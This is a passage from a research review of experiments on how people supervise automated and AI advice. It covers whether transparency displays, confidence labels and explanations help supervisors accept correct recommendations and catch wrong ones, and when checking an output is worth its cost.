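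Lack of time cannot be the main obstacle, though. Students in the 2024 experiment had 25 seconds and took about 11 to reach a correct decision, and they reported less workload with the fuller display. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), Tatasciore and Loft tested a message that told people to take their time and check the display carefully. It appeared when a person's trust in the system did not match the system's performance, but it did not make their decisions more accurate.

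Evidence on the effect of higher stakes is mixed. In the first of the two new experiments, students lost more of their bonus for mistakes on missions marked as high-risk, but they were no more accurate on those missions. An earlier experiment with the same method found that higher stakes led people to check more and to reject more wrong advice.

The chart helps people with their own mistakes, and this accounts for most of the gain in acceptance. It probably also reassures them, which cancels part of the improvement it could make to error detection.

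### When advice is more or less reliable

People have less reason to examine advice that is nearly always right. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested whether more detail would keep people alert. They divided 193 participants into four groups. An automated adviser, the Recommender, had accurate information on either 65% or 90% of missions, and a chart showed either its final scores (medium detail) or the scores and how it had reached them (high detail).

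Participants also had to judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate. The researchers counted an acceptance as correct only if this judgement was correct too, so their rates are not directly comparable with those of the other experiments. Correct acceptance averaged 88% with medium detail and 94% with high detail. It was clearly lower for the less reliable system when participants saw medium detail, but reliability made no significant difference when they saw high detail. The extra information therefore helped people keep using the less reliable system when it was right.

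More detail did not similarly help people catch the more reliable system's errors. With the high-detail display, people rejected 76% of wrong recommendations from the less reliable system but only 65% from the more reliable one. With medium detail, they rejected 67% from the more reliable system. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that participants examined the details less closely when the advice was usually right, much as people watched the gauges less carefully when an alarm seldom missed a failure.

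The evidence for this drop is weaker than the evidence on acceptance. The researchers had planned the comparison that showed the drop, but the effect of reliability did not differ significantly between displays, and each person using the more reliable system saw at most 12 wrong recommendations.

### Attaching a confidence level to the advice

A confidence level could show supervisors which recommendations to check most carefully. In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the 131 students saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being correct. In every 100 missions, 5 of the 50 "highly confident" recommendations were wrong, compared with 20 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones.

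| Recommendation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 88% | 73% |
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% |
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% |

Students who saw the labels rejected more advice, both right and wrong, when confidence was lower, and they took longer to decide. They were equally able to tell right advice from wrong with both labels, and overall they did no better than students without labels. Tatasciore and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to the equal number of missions with each label, which let the shifts toward rejecting and accepting advice cancel out.

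In the table, results under the "somewhat confident" label were almost the same as with no label, which suggests that the lower confidence level did not prompt much extra scrutiny. The main change came under the "highly confident" label, where students accepted more recommendations. This raised correct acceptance by three percentage points and lowered error detection by nine. Since nine in ten of those recommendations were right, the tradeoff was reasonable for accuracy alone, but it would be a poor one wherever a rare error does great harm. The comparison with unlabelled advice involves different students, and the researchers did not test it separately for each label.

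The labels shifted decisions in much the same way with both displays. The researchers had hoped that lower confidence would send students to the chart and so make the high-detail display more useful, but it did not.

A confidence level can be more useful when low confidence means the advice is probably wrong. In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. The aid was correct 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% when it was low. Pilots who saw its current confidence followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Some of the pilots who saw the current confidence did the opposite of the advice whenever confidence was low, which would have been right three times in four. The same strategy with the "somewhat confident" vehicle advice would have been wrong on 60% of missions.

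Bartlett and McCarley, by contrast, found that showing an aid's estimate of its own certainty did not help people use its advice in a simpler task, judging whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. This was true whether the estimate was a percentage or a likelihood ratio. Wiczorek and Manzey's alarms with red and amber stages had saved people effort, but those people also had a second task. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that confidence levels may matter more when supervisors are too busy to check everything.

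Confidence levels also have a limit that the experiment deliberately excluded by using accurate labels. A system that has missed a storm cannot lower its confidence because of it, so it may report high confidence in the cases where the supervisor's own information matters most.

### Information with and without a recommendation

If a recommendation makes people less careful with the details, one remedy is to show the details without the recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, expected extra information to help more when people had to choose for themselves. They gave 142 students no chart, a medium-detail chart or a high-detail chart. Every student completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without one. The recommendation was wrong on 17.5% of missions, and the chart contained the same kinds of error with or without a recommendation.

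The results contradicted the prediction. Students chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without. Among students given a recommendation, those with a chart were right 91% of the time, significantly more often than those without a chart. Among students given no recommendation, those with a chart were right 86% of the time, and the chart made no significant difference.

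The evidence that details are useful only alongside advice is weak, because the direct test of whether the chart's effect depended on the recommendation was not significant (p = 0.28). Still, the result counts somewhat against the idea that the chart mainly corrects people's own mistakes, since the chart should then have also helped people who were choosing alone.

After each choice, students with a chart also judged whether its information was accurate. They were right on 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one. The difference was statistically significant and fits the idea that people examine details more closely when they haven't been given a recommendation, but it is only one percentage point.

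Both figures are high, which is more informative. Roughly a third of the missions contained wrong information, so students who judged 93% of all missions correctly must have noticed at least three-quarters of the faulty charts. People can evidently find errors in this kind of display when they have up to a minute and know they must report them. Asking directly about the system's accuracy might therefore improve error detection. The experiment did not test this, because every student with a chart had to answer the question.

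Older experiments provide stronger evidence for aids that give information without recommending an action. In 1990, Crocoll and Coury gave participants in a simulated air-defence task an aircraft's status, a recommended action, or both. All three kinds of help worked well when the aid was right, but when it was wrong, performance suffered least among participants who had received only the status information.

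In 2001, Sarter and Schroeder found a similar difference among pilots flying simulated approaches in icy conditions. One display showed where ice was forming, and another told pilots how to respond. Both displays reduced stalls when they were accurate. Pilots did worse with an inaccurate display than with none, and the harm was greater when the display gave instructions.

These findings are compatible with the higher overall accuracy that Gegoff and colleagues found with recommendations. Suppose that students accept 94% of right recommendations and reject 65% of wrong ones. If the recommendation is wrong on 17.5% of missions, they choose correctly 89% of the time. Suppose also that without recommendations they would choose correctly 85% of the time, including on the missions where the recommendation would have been wrong. Recommendations would then raise overall accuracy from 85% to 89%,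 but lower it from 85% to 65% on the missions where they are wrong.

In experiments comparing different kinds of aid, people generally cope worse with failures when the aid chooses the action than when it only analyses the situation. However, much of this evidence concerns how well people take over when an aid stops working altogether, in which case they know they have no help. A supervisor given a wrong recommendation first has to notice that it is wrong.

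## How far the results hold in other tasks and professions

Most of the evidence on showing a system's reasons comes from students choosing between two uncrewed vehicles. Researchers have also studied nuclear plant operators, people selecting job applicants and people searching X-ray images for cancer. Three reviews that combined experiments from many tasks disagree about whether fuller displays improve performance.

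### Why the reviews disagree

van de Merwe and colleagues found a mostly favourable trend in their 17 experiments on safety-critical work. They counted any display that let people see more of what the automation was doing or why. Performance could mean decision accuracy, response time, reaching a goal or even people's ratings of their own work. The studies reported their statistics too unevenly for the researchers to pool them, so the trend is a tally of findings and gives no average effect.

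Most of these experiments cannot show whether people reject wrong outputs. In six, people only watched the automation, and in five they supervised it and stepped in when necessary. In the other six, they judged proposals. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that people in three of those six got better at both accepting right proposals and rejecting wrong ones, but mention only overall accuracy when describing two of the three more fully. All three concerned plans for uninhabited vehicles, and the later pooled vehicle experiments showed a clear gain only in accepting right proposals.

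Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) conducted a meta-analysis of 81 studies. According to the summary in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, transparency had, on average, a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. The meta-analysis counted very different things as transparency, including raw data, a system's confidence in its answers and advance instruction about its algorithm. It measured the joint accuracy of the person and the automation.

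Rajabiyazdi (2023) questioned in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* whether such different displays belong in one comparison, and grouped experiments by how many types of information the fuller display added. Of 46 eligible experiments, 30 measured task performance. One analysis covered ten experiments that added a single type of information, such as the automation's status. Rajabiyazdi concludes in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that these ten do not establish an average improvement in task performance across comparable studies.

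That claim is weaker than saying transparency has no effect, because ten varied studies could easily miss a modest benefit. But Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for publication bias, journals' tendency to favour positive results, which would make the evidence for a benefit look stronger than it is.

Both meta-analyses could be right. Adding several types of information, as the high-detail vehicle display does, may help more than adding one. The effect may also vary so much between tasks that an average is of little use to a designer. Neither average separates detecting errors from accepting correct outputs, so the effect on error detection has to be judged from the individual experiments.

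### Nuclear plant operators

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in a simulator of a whole nuclear plant. Two concerned the automation of individual components, such as controllers, protections and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. Operators normally see little of what these devices do. The new displays showed automatic activity next to each component, and separate displays let crews monitor controllers and programs in detail. Crews also received spoken messages.

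Van de Merwe and colleagues report that crews using these displays responded faster to disturbances, noticed more deviations in the plant and reached more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up. The crews also found the work less complex. Spoken messages improved operators' ratings of their own situation awareness only when the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

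In the other experiment, a program took over the procedure for starting the plant from cold. Two extra displays showed which step the program was on, its past and coming actions, and any alerts. Crews with these displays reached no more of their goals than crews who had to work out the state of the plant from its readings. They also noticed fewer deviations and checked less of the plant information.

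van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews could not watch the plant and the program at once, and that the separate screens drew their attention. Separate screens can't be the whole explanation, because the component-level experiments used some too. The type of automation, the displays and the operators' role all changed between the experiments, so it is unclear which of them removed the benefit.

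The tasks also involved different kinds of error detection. The crews were looking for problems in the plant, whereas the students in the vehicle task were judging a recommendation. A display of the program's activity may help someone judge the program but leave them less attention for the plant. This problem hardly arises when the supervisor has one recommendation to consider at a time.

### Whether the details expose the error

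An explanation is most likely to reveal an error when it conflicts with what the supervisor can see elsewhere. In the vehicle task, for example, the chart might give the wrong number for a storm that was visible on the map. Other explanations contain less that supervisors can compare with what they see.

In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 126 people looked for a hostile ship among six on a screen. Participants moved their own ship step by step to see which of the others reacted. The hostile ship either closed in on the participant's ship (hunting) or copied its movements (shadowing). From the sixth move, a program highlighted the most suspicious ship. Half of the participants also saw the reason, for example that a ship had been shadowing them for 13 of the last 15 moves.

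The program's choices were right 87% of the time on average. People who used it found the right ship and behaviour on 75% of trials, compared with about 50% for people working alone in earlier experiments. Showing the reasons made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants followed 68% of wrong highlights without the reasons and 74% with them, so they detected 32% and 26% of the errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

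People did seem to read the reasons, since they paused longer when the text first appeared, and they trusted the program slightly more. But the text only restated the count behind the program's choice. If a patrolling ship happened to keep moving the same way as the participant, the program could wrongly identify it as the shadowing ship, and the text would give an accurate count of the matching moves. A low count might hint at weak evidence, but the text didn't indicate which ship was actually shadowing. The text also did little to help participants identify the behaviour, because those who chose the right ship named its behaviour correctly 93% of the time with or without it.

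*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that people could check against a document. Across five experiments, 1,403 participants each judged whether 16 applicants were suitable for a job. Half of the applicants met the criteria. Most participants received advice, which was wrong for about four of the 16 applicants, while control groups received no advice.

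Three of the experiments varied whether the advice came with an explanation. In two, a heatmap coloured the words in the applicant's CV that were supposedly most important to the AI's advice. The third showed a bar for each selection criterion, green if the applicant fully met it and red otherwise. The table shows the share of correct decisions, and its last column combines explained and unexplained advice.

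| Explanation | No advice | Advice alone | Advice with explanation | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds per CV | 71% | 74% | 74% | 61% |
| Heatmap, no time limit | 73% | 73% | 74% | 62% |
| Bars | 72% | 73% | 74% | 63% |

Each decision had only two options, so the last column is the error detection rate. That rate is about ten percentage points below the accuracy of people who had no advice, so wrong advice misled some people who would otherwise have decided correctly.

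Explanations did not reliably change how often people rejected wrong advice. They raised the odds of rejection by 26% in the first experiment in the table, lowered them by 25% in the second and raised them by 7% in the third, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Explanations also did not significantly improve the use of correct advice, although they did in the vehicle task.

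A heatmap shows which words influenced the AI but not whether the applicant meets a criterion, so the participant still has to read the CV. With the bars, people did not catch a significantly larger share of errors, and they became more confident in their decisions after wrong advice. Cecil and colleagues chose the bars because they could reveal a contradiction, for instance when every bar is green but the AI rates the applicant unsuitable, which should have made them more useful than a heatmap.

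One experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results* was more encouraging. Its 72 students steered a ship away from a collision using an aid that recommended a direction. The task's navigation rules favoured turning right to pass behind the other ship, and students in an earlier study had often rejected correct advice to turn left. In the new experiment, the aid took the rules into account and the researchers told the students so. The students then followed correct left-turn advice 61% of the time, up from 48%, and wrong advice 68% of the time, down from 85%.

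Error detection thus rose from 15% to 32%, but it is unclear whether the explanation caused the increase, because the aid's algorithm changed along with the instructions and the two figures come from separate studies. Each student in the new experiment saw only four wrong recommendations. Students also followed correct advice to turn only slightly more often than wrong advice (72% and 68%), so they could barely tell the two apart.

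None of these experiments compared an explanation that exposes errors with an otherwise similar one that does not. The idea that exposing errors matters is an inference from the differences between tasks, and the result with the bars is some evidence against it.

### Telling people how accurate the system is

Some displays give a system's track record or confidence but not the reasons for its output. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, studied such a display in simulated breast cancer screening. Their 645 participants, who needed no medical training, each examined 200 X-ray images, 12 of which contained a cancer. An aid drew red boxes around suspicious areas and, depending on the version, correctly boxed 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers. For each version, the researchers told one group this figure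 and withheld it from another, and a further group had no aid.

Knowing the figure made people more willing to report a cancer, and their sensitivity was lower, but the number of cancers they missed did not change. False alarms rose with the 33% and 67% versions but not with the 83% version. In a clinic, such a rise would mean calling back more healthy women for tests without finding more cancers.

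The figure was easy to misread because it gave the share of cancers that the aid boxed correctly, not the share of boxes that were correct. Every version also put boxes on 47 of the 188 cancer-free images, so only ten of the best version's 58 boxes (17%) were correct. In the weakest version, 7% of the boxes were correct. Users of Schuler's drone alarm had similar trouble with detection rates.

Misplaced trust in the boxes does not explain the whole pattern, however, because if it did, the 83% figure should have misled people most. Kunar and colleagues also suggest that people who knew the aid was weak may have stopped using it. Consistent with this, people who knew the aid's figure raised about as many false alarms as people with no aid, while those who used the weakest version without knowing its figure raised fewer. The researchers did not ask participants what they thought of the aid,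 so they could not test either explanation.

A warning may reduce over-reliance on automated aids more than a percentage does. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) found that telling people about the drawbacks of computer-aided detection had no effect on over-reliance in one experiment. In the next, a stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced it, and they found a similar result when cancers were rarer.

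The second ship-collision experiment tested confidence levels instead. Half of its 56 students saw a percentage beside each recommendation.

| | Without confidence | With confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct turn advice followed | 75% | 76% |
| Wrong turn advice followed | 51% | 61% |

Neither difference was significant, and each student saw only eight wrong recommendations. Confidence labels also did not improve accuracy in the vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues.

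The ship aid's percentages were also a poor measure of how often it was wrong. On the hardest problems, it showed confidence levels of 65% to 69% and was wrong five times in 12. On the easiest, it showed 75% to 80% and was never wrong. The percentages ranked the problems correctly but understated how much the aid's reliability varied. Students followed less advice on hard problems whether or not they saw the percentages, so the percentages may have added little to what they had already noticed.

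Refusals in this task are also hard to treat as detected errors. Advice counted as wrong if it scored worse on safety, efficiency and the navigation rules combined. In the published results, students who rejected wrong advice passed about 21 pixels from the other ship, while those who followed it passed at 56 to 58 pixels. Rejecting the advice therefore seems to have led to the more dangerous course, which makes the experiment a doubtful test of error detection.

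### How often the system is right

When a system is unreliable, there is more doubt for details to resolve. In *The Impact of AI Transparency and Reliability on Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) varied the reliability of an AI that helped 54 people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For each participant, the AI was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, with 20 predictions at each level. One group saw only the AI's answer. A second also saw how income varied with the two features that mattered most to the AI, such as education and type of job. A third saw all this and the AI's confidence.

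At 60% reliability, both groups that saw extra details accepted more correct predictions than the group that saw only the answer. The details made no significant difference to acceptance at 75% or 90%. They did not significantly change how many wrong predictions people rejected at any level.

The result on acceptance agrees with that of Gegoff and colleagues, whose high-detail vehicle display helped people keep using the less reliable adviser when it was right. Each experiment varied both reliability and detail, so this pattern has firmer support than one drawn from separate studies. The null result for error detection is less certain because it rests on limited data. In the income task, each participant saw eight wrong predictions at 60% reliability, five at 75% and only two at 90%, and the 54 participants were split among three displays.

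The content of the explanations may also have limited error detection. A chart showing that most people with a certain education earn less than $50,000 can make a wrong prediction look reasonable for someone who is an exception. Participants took longer to reject wrong predictions with the fullest display than with the plainest, possibly because they thought harder, but they did not catch significantly more of them.

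The advice was right 75% of the time in both the 2024 vehicle experiment and the personnel-selection experiments, but giving reasons clearly improved acceptance only in the vehicle task. Reliability alone therefore doesn't explain why some experiments found a benefit and others didn't.

### Expertise, time pressure and attention

Experts might make better use of details because they know what to look for, but few experiments have tested this. Of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, 12 used students or other non-experts. The licensed nuclear crews benefited from one set of displays but not another, so expertise did not guarantee a benefit. In another of the reviewed experiments, airline pilots judged an automated planner's suggestions for diverting aircraft. They checked the suggestions less when the display showed more information. Less checking could save time or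 let errors through, depending on what the display already showed.

Cecil and colleagues compared students with 242 human resources employees, giving both groups 45 seconds for each CV. When the advice was wrong, the employees decided correctly 56% of the time and the students 58%, so working in the field apparently did not protect people from wrong advice. The two experiments varied whether the advice came from an AI or a colleague, but they included no explanations, so they do not show whether explanations help experts more than novices.

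Evidence on time pressure is more direct. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* reports a vehicle experiment in which people had either 12 or 25 seconds to decide. The shorter limit made decisions less accurate and raised workload. A fuller display improved accuracy but did not reduce the effects of the shorter limit. Extra time does not make every explanation useful. When Cecil and colleagues removed the time limit in their second heatmap experiment, explanations still did not significantly improve decisions. However, they made that change between experiments and did not randomly assign participants to different limits.

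People may also need spare attention to use an explanation. In the hostile-ship task, participants had to remember how six ships had responded over many moves. Patton and colleagues suggest that this left little capacity for the written reasons, but the researchers did not test this by varying the memory load.

*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* provides some support. In the vehicle experiment it reports, extra detail helped only people with better attention control. Some supervisors could therefore benefit even when a study finds no average effect. The researchers assigned the displays but could not assign attention control, so other differences between the two groups, such as motivation or general ability, might explain part of the result.

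## Details that supervisors must ask for or look up

Supervisors can get some information only by clicking, taking time or paying for it. The heat image in the chemical plant simulation was an example. Supervisors have to decide whether to look at such information before they know what it will show.

### When checking pays

The decision depends on three estimates: how likely the output is to be wrong, how much harm would follow from accepting a wrong one, and how much a check would cost. Checking pays when the expected loss it avoids is greater than its cost. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, derives this rule for readers who can either check a research paper or trust it on its author's reputation. Let q be the chance that an output is wrong, D the damage from using a wrong one and K the cost of a check. Someone who would otherwise accept the output should check it when

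qD ≥ K

The upper limit in Schuler's rule for alarms is the same condition written differently. It assumes that a check always finds the error. If a check finds only a share s of errors, the condition becomes sqD ≥ K.

Suppose a program approves invoices and is wrong on 5% of them. An undetected error costs $200, and a check takes $6 of staff time. A check that finds every error is worth doing because it avoids an expected loss of $10 per invoice. A check that finds only half of the errors avoids just $5, which is less than it costs. A supervisor who mistakenly believes the program errs on only 2% of invoices will expect a check to avoid at most $4 in losses and will skip it, although a reliable check would have saved the firm an average of $4 per invoice after staff costs.

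A supervisor who makes a check gives up whatever else they could have done with the time. Kuhle's readers have a fixed amount of attention, so they give up more with each check as papers become easier to write and more of them compete for that attention. The share of papers that anyone checks then falls towards zero, and readers accept or ignore papers on reputation alone. Students in the chemical plant likewise checked fewer alarms when they had more other work.

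People do respond to the effort and benefits of checking, at least in simple tasks. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), 731 people had to find the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for accuracy was larger and when the AI's explanation was easier to check. Adding an explanation made no difference to how often they accepted wrong answers in easy mazes, but they did so less often in harder mazes because checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze.

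Vasconcelos and colleagues think explanations may have failed to help in some experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. Guessing the calories in a photographed meal, for instance, is about as much work as checking an AI's figures for each ingredient. The heatmaps in the personnel-selection experiments had the same weakness. Mazes are a favourable case for explanations, though, because a route is hard to find but easy to confirm, whereas many professional judgements are hard both to make and to confirm.

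In interviews for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants said they decide whether to check a language model's output by considering the consequences of an error. When people did not check, it usually seemed to be because they lacked knowledge of the subject. If so, checking takes the most effort for the people who are least able to spot an error unaided.

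### Choosing the fuller display

Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether people use details better when they ask for them. In their two new vehicle experiments, each student had missions with a fixed display and another 50 on which they could choose low or high detail. The researchers expected students who chose the chart to read it more thoroughly and so reject more wrong recommendations.

In the first experiment, students previewed the map, rated each mission's difficulty from 1 to 10, and then picked a display. In the second, they began with low detail and could click for more at any time. The chart appeared without delay and caused little clutter, so the main drawback was the effort of reading it.

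| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 88 |
| Missions on which they chose high detail | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 16% | 24% |
| Students who always chose it | 5% | 14% |

Students in the first experiment chose high detail for missions they had rated as harder (5.5 on average, compared with 3.9 for the others). They chose it on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, which was not a reliable difference. Under the checking rule, higher stakes should matter as much as a higher chance of error. The students seem to have asked for details when they felt unsure of the answer, without much regard for the consequences of a mistake.

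Participants were no more accurate when they could choose the level of detail than when it was fixed. Neither their sensitivity nor their error detection rate differed reliably between choice, fixed low detail and fixed high detail in either experiment. In the first experiment, they accepted 91% of correct recommendations when they could choose, which was more than with fixed low detail but no more than with fixed high detail. Choosing made the work feel more demanding in the first experiment, but not in the second.

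These results do not show whether the students asked for the chart too rarely. They asked for it mainly on hard missions, where they would have made more mistakes anyway, so comparing missions with and without the chart would be misleading. The students also had little to gain from choosing well when to ask for it, because even the fixed high-detail display had not improved sensitivity in the first experiment.

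People asked for details more often in an earlier vehicle experiment, reported in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020). According to Tatasciore and colleagues, participants who could request details did so on 68% of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through every level of detail in a fixed order, trusted the system more and were about as accurate. The gain in speed is probably partly due to the comparison, since people who can skip steps tend to finish sooner. When Tatasciore and colleagues compared free choice with displays that stayed on the screen, free choice did not make correct decisions any faster.

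### When an explanation takes the place of a check

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants chose vehicles for missions with the help of imperfect advice. They could use a calculator to verify the advice, but they incurred a financial penalty for doing so. The researchers varied the stakes of each decision through the payment scheme and gave different participants more or less transparent displays.

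When the stakes were high, people bought more checks, rejected more of the wrong advice, and reported a higher workload. People with the more transparent display bought fewer checks, but their decisions were no more accurate. They also didn't spend extra time on high-stakes decisions, as people without it did.

Loft and colleagues count the reduction in checking as a benefit because people saved effort without losing accuracy. That is reasonable if the display gave people the same information as the calculator would have. The reduction is less reassuring when the display repeats the system's own mistake, because a separate calculation could then reveal an error that the display does not. The average accuracy of decisions cannot show which case applies.

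Higher stakes led people to pay for the calculator in this study but did not lead Tatasciore and colleagues' students to ask for the free chart, although both studies varied risk in the same way. The kind of information may explain the difference. The calculator let people verify the advice, whereas the chart showed how the Recommender had arrived at it, and someone worried about a serious mistake may value the calculator more. No experiment has offered people both and varied the stakes.

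Explanations also reduced checking in a fact-checking task. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or call for more research. In the same window, participants could click to open two documents on which the AI had based its verdict. They named this evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used it less often when the AI also gave a written explanation. They turned to it mainly when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed, so they would have little reason to check a wrong explanation that reads well.

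People probably also check details less often when the details are harder to reach. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier question-answering study in which people opened at least one of the linked external sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Participants in the newer study used evidence more, but this can't be attributed entirely to easier access. The tasks differed, and the newer study's instructions told participants to judge whether the AI's verdict was fit to release, which gave them a reason to look at the evidence.

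Eye-tracking shows the same displacement when both kinds of information are already visible. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice drew people's gaze towards the explanations and away from the shift plan they were deciding about. The explanations did not change how much of the advice people accepted or make them more confident. The researchers conclude that the explanation replaced independent checking and served as reassurance. Gaze alone cannot establish that, since a person might need less time with the plan after reading a good explanation, but it does confirm that reading explanations can reduce the time people spend looking at the data.

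Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research on conversational AI in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They write that links to sources make an answer easier to verify, while an explanation may make the answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

### Why information on the screen goes unused

Displaying a detail makes it easier to check, but reading it still takes effort. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 participants predicted whether university students would drop out, saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. To catch careless participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling them to pick the wrong answer. Of those who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. Across the study, people spent less than five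 seconds on the AI's explanation in 45% of cases.

Spillner and colleagues admit that they hid the instruction too well. They had also put it in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. In general, people spent a little over half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it did not. Spending less time in these cases is somewhat sensible, because matching answers are more likely to be right than conflicting ones, but it means that people give the least attention to mistakes they share with the system.

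Skimming did not obviously make people less accurate. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than 20 seconds, perhaps because people spent longer on the hard cases.

In human factors research, complacency means insufficient monitoring or cross-checking of an automated system. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment on complacency in which engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check all of its output against tank levels, flow rates and a graph of recent readings, but each reading appeared only when they clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds. They had two other tasks to do at the same time.

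The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it missed two of ten faults during training. In the test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Warned only | Warned and saw missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was active | 14.4 | 19.1 |
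| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

With only 23 students in the analysis, the percentages are rough, but the difference at the first missed fault is large. Students apparently raised their estimate of how likely the aid was to miss a fault after seeing it miss one, but a general warning had little effect. Those who had only been warned caught up once the aid missed a fault during the test. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings also have weak and mixed effects on users of conversational AI, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising.

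Experiencing missed alarms made students watch more closely when the aid was silent, but it did not make them more suspicious of its diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74% of all students carried out the wrong repair when the diagnosis was false. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, students who saw false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but checked no more often while the aid was silent. People apparently judge the reliability of each of a system's functions separately.

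Opening 60% of the readings is not necessarily careless. Bahner and colleagues compared the students with someone who verifies every diagnosis completely. The checking rule instead weighs the value of another reading against the effort of opening it, and these students had other work and an aid that had just been right nine times. Thoroughness still mattered, since the students who caught the false diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for the earlier faults, compared with 49% among those who missed it.

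About a fifth of the students who carried out the wrong repair, only three or four people, had opened every reading needed to disprove the diagnosis. Unlike the others, they had the evidence they needed but did not recognise that it contradicted the aid. Blanchard and colleagues separate attempted from successful verification for this reason, and most of the studies they reviewed measured only whether people relied on the answer.

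## Missing, poor-quality and faint information

Students in the life-support simulation could open accurate readings, but other supervisors may check everything available and still lack good evidence. During an automated landing, for example, the software that recommended the airport may have had no data about a closed runway. A camera may show the ground only through fog. The autopilot may have stopped steering, but with so little immediate effect that the instruments hardly move.

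These are examples of missing data, a degraded view and a faint failure, each of which can leave an error undetected in a different way. The table gives the effects that signal detection theory would predict.

| | What reaches the supervisor | Sensitivity | Response bias | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | A normal-looking output from incomplete inputs | Close to zero for these errors, unless the data are visible elsewhere | Depends on the system's general record | Short, because nothing prompts a second look |
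| Degraded view | All the evidence, but blurred or noisy | Lower for every judgement | A stronger reason to lean towards the system's answer | Longer for people who keep looking, shorter for people who accept the answer |
| Faint failure | Accurate readings that barely change at first | Low at first, then rising as the deviation grows | Determines how large a deviation the supervisor waits for | Long |

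### Data missing from the calculation

Suppose an aid ranks two airports for a diverted flight by averaging four scores for each, leaving out any that are missing.

| | Weather | Fuel | Connections | Maintenance | Aid's average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport A | 90 | 80 | 85 | Missing (really 20) | 85 | 69 |
| Airport B | 80 | 75 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 79 |

The aid puts Airport A first, although B is better. A pilot who sees only the averages cannot detect the problem, while one who sees every score can notice that the maintenance score is missing but must still realize that this matters and guess what the score might be. The arithmetic is correct, so checking it will not help unless the pilot also checks what went into it.

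In *Interaction of Automation Visibility and Information Quality in Flight Deck Information Automation* (2017), Dorneich, Dudley and colleagues tested pilots with a real aid for diverting flights, varying the quality of its information and how much of its processing the pilots could see. According to Iowa State University, Dudley developed the aid to help pilots decide when and where to divert, taking into account later schedules for aircraft, crew, maintenance and passengers.

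Pilots found poor information hard to detect even when they could see much of the processing. When information was missing and they reported a high workload, they tended to choose the aid's top-ranked plan although it was not the best. An earlier account, *Evaluation of Information Quality and Automation Visibility in Information Automation* (Dorneich, Dudley and colleagues, 2015), links this over-trust to the occasions when pilots failed to compensate for the poor information, so some pilots evidently did compensate some of the time. Because the pilots rated their own workload, the result doesn't establish that being busy caused the over-trust. Pilots who found a problem confusing may have reported more work and also fallen back on the top plan.

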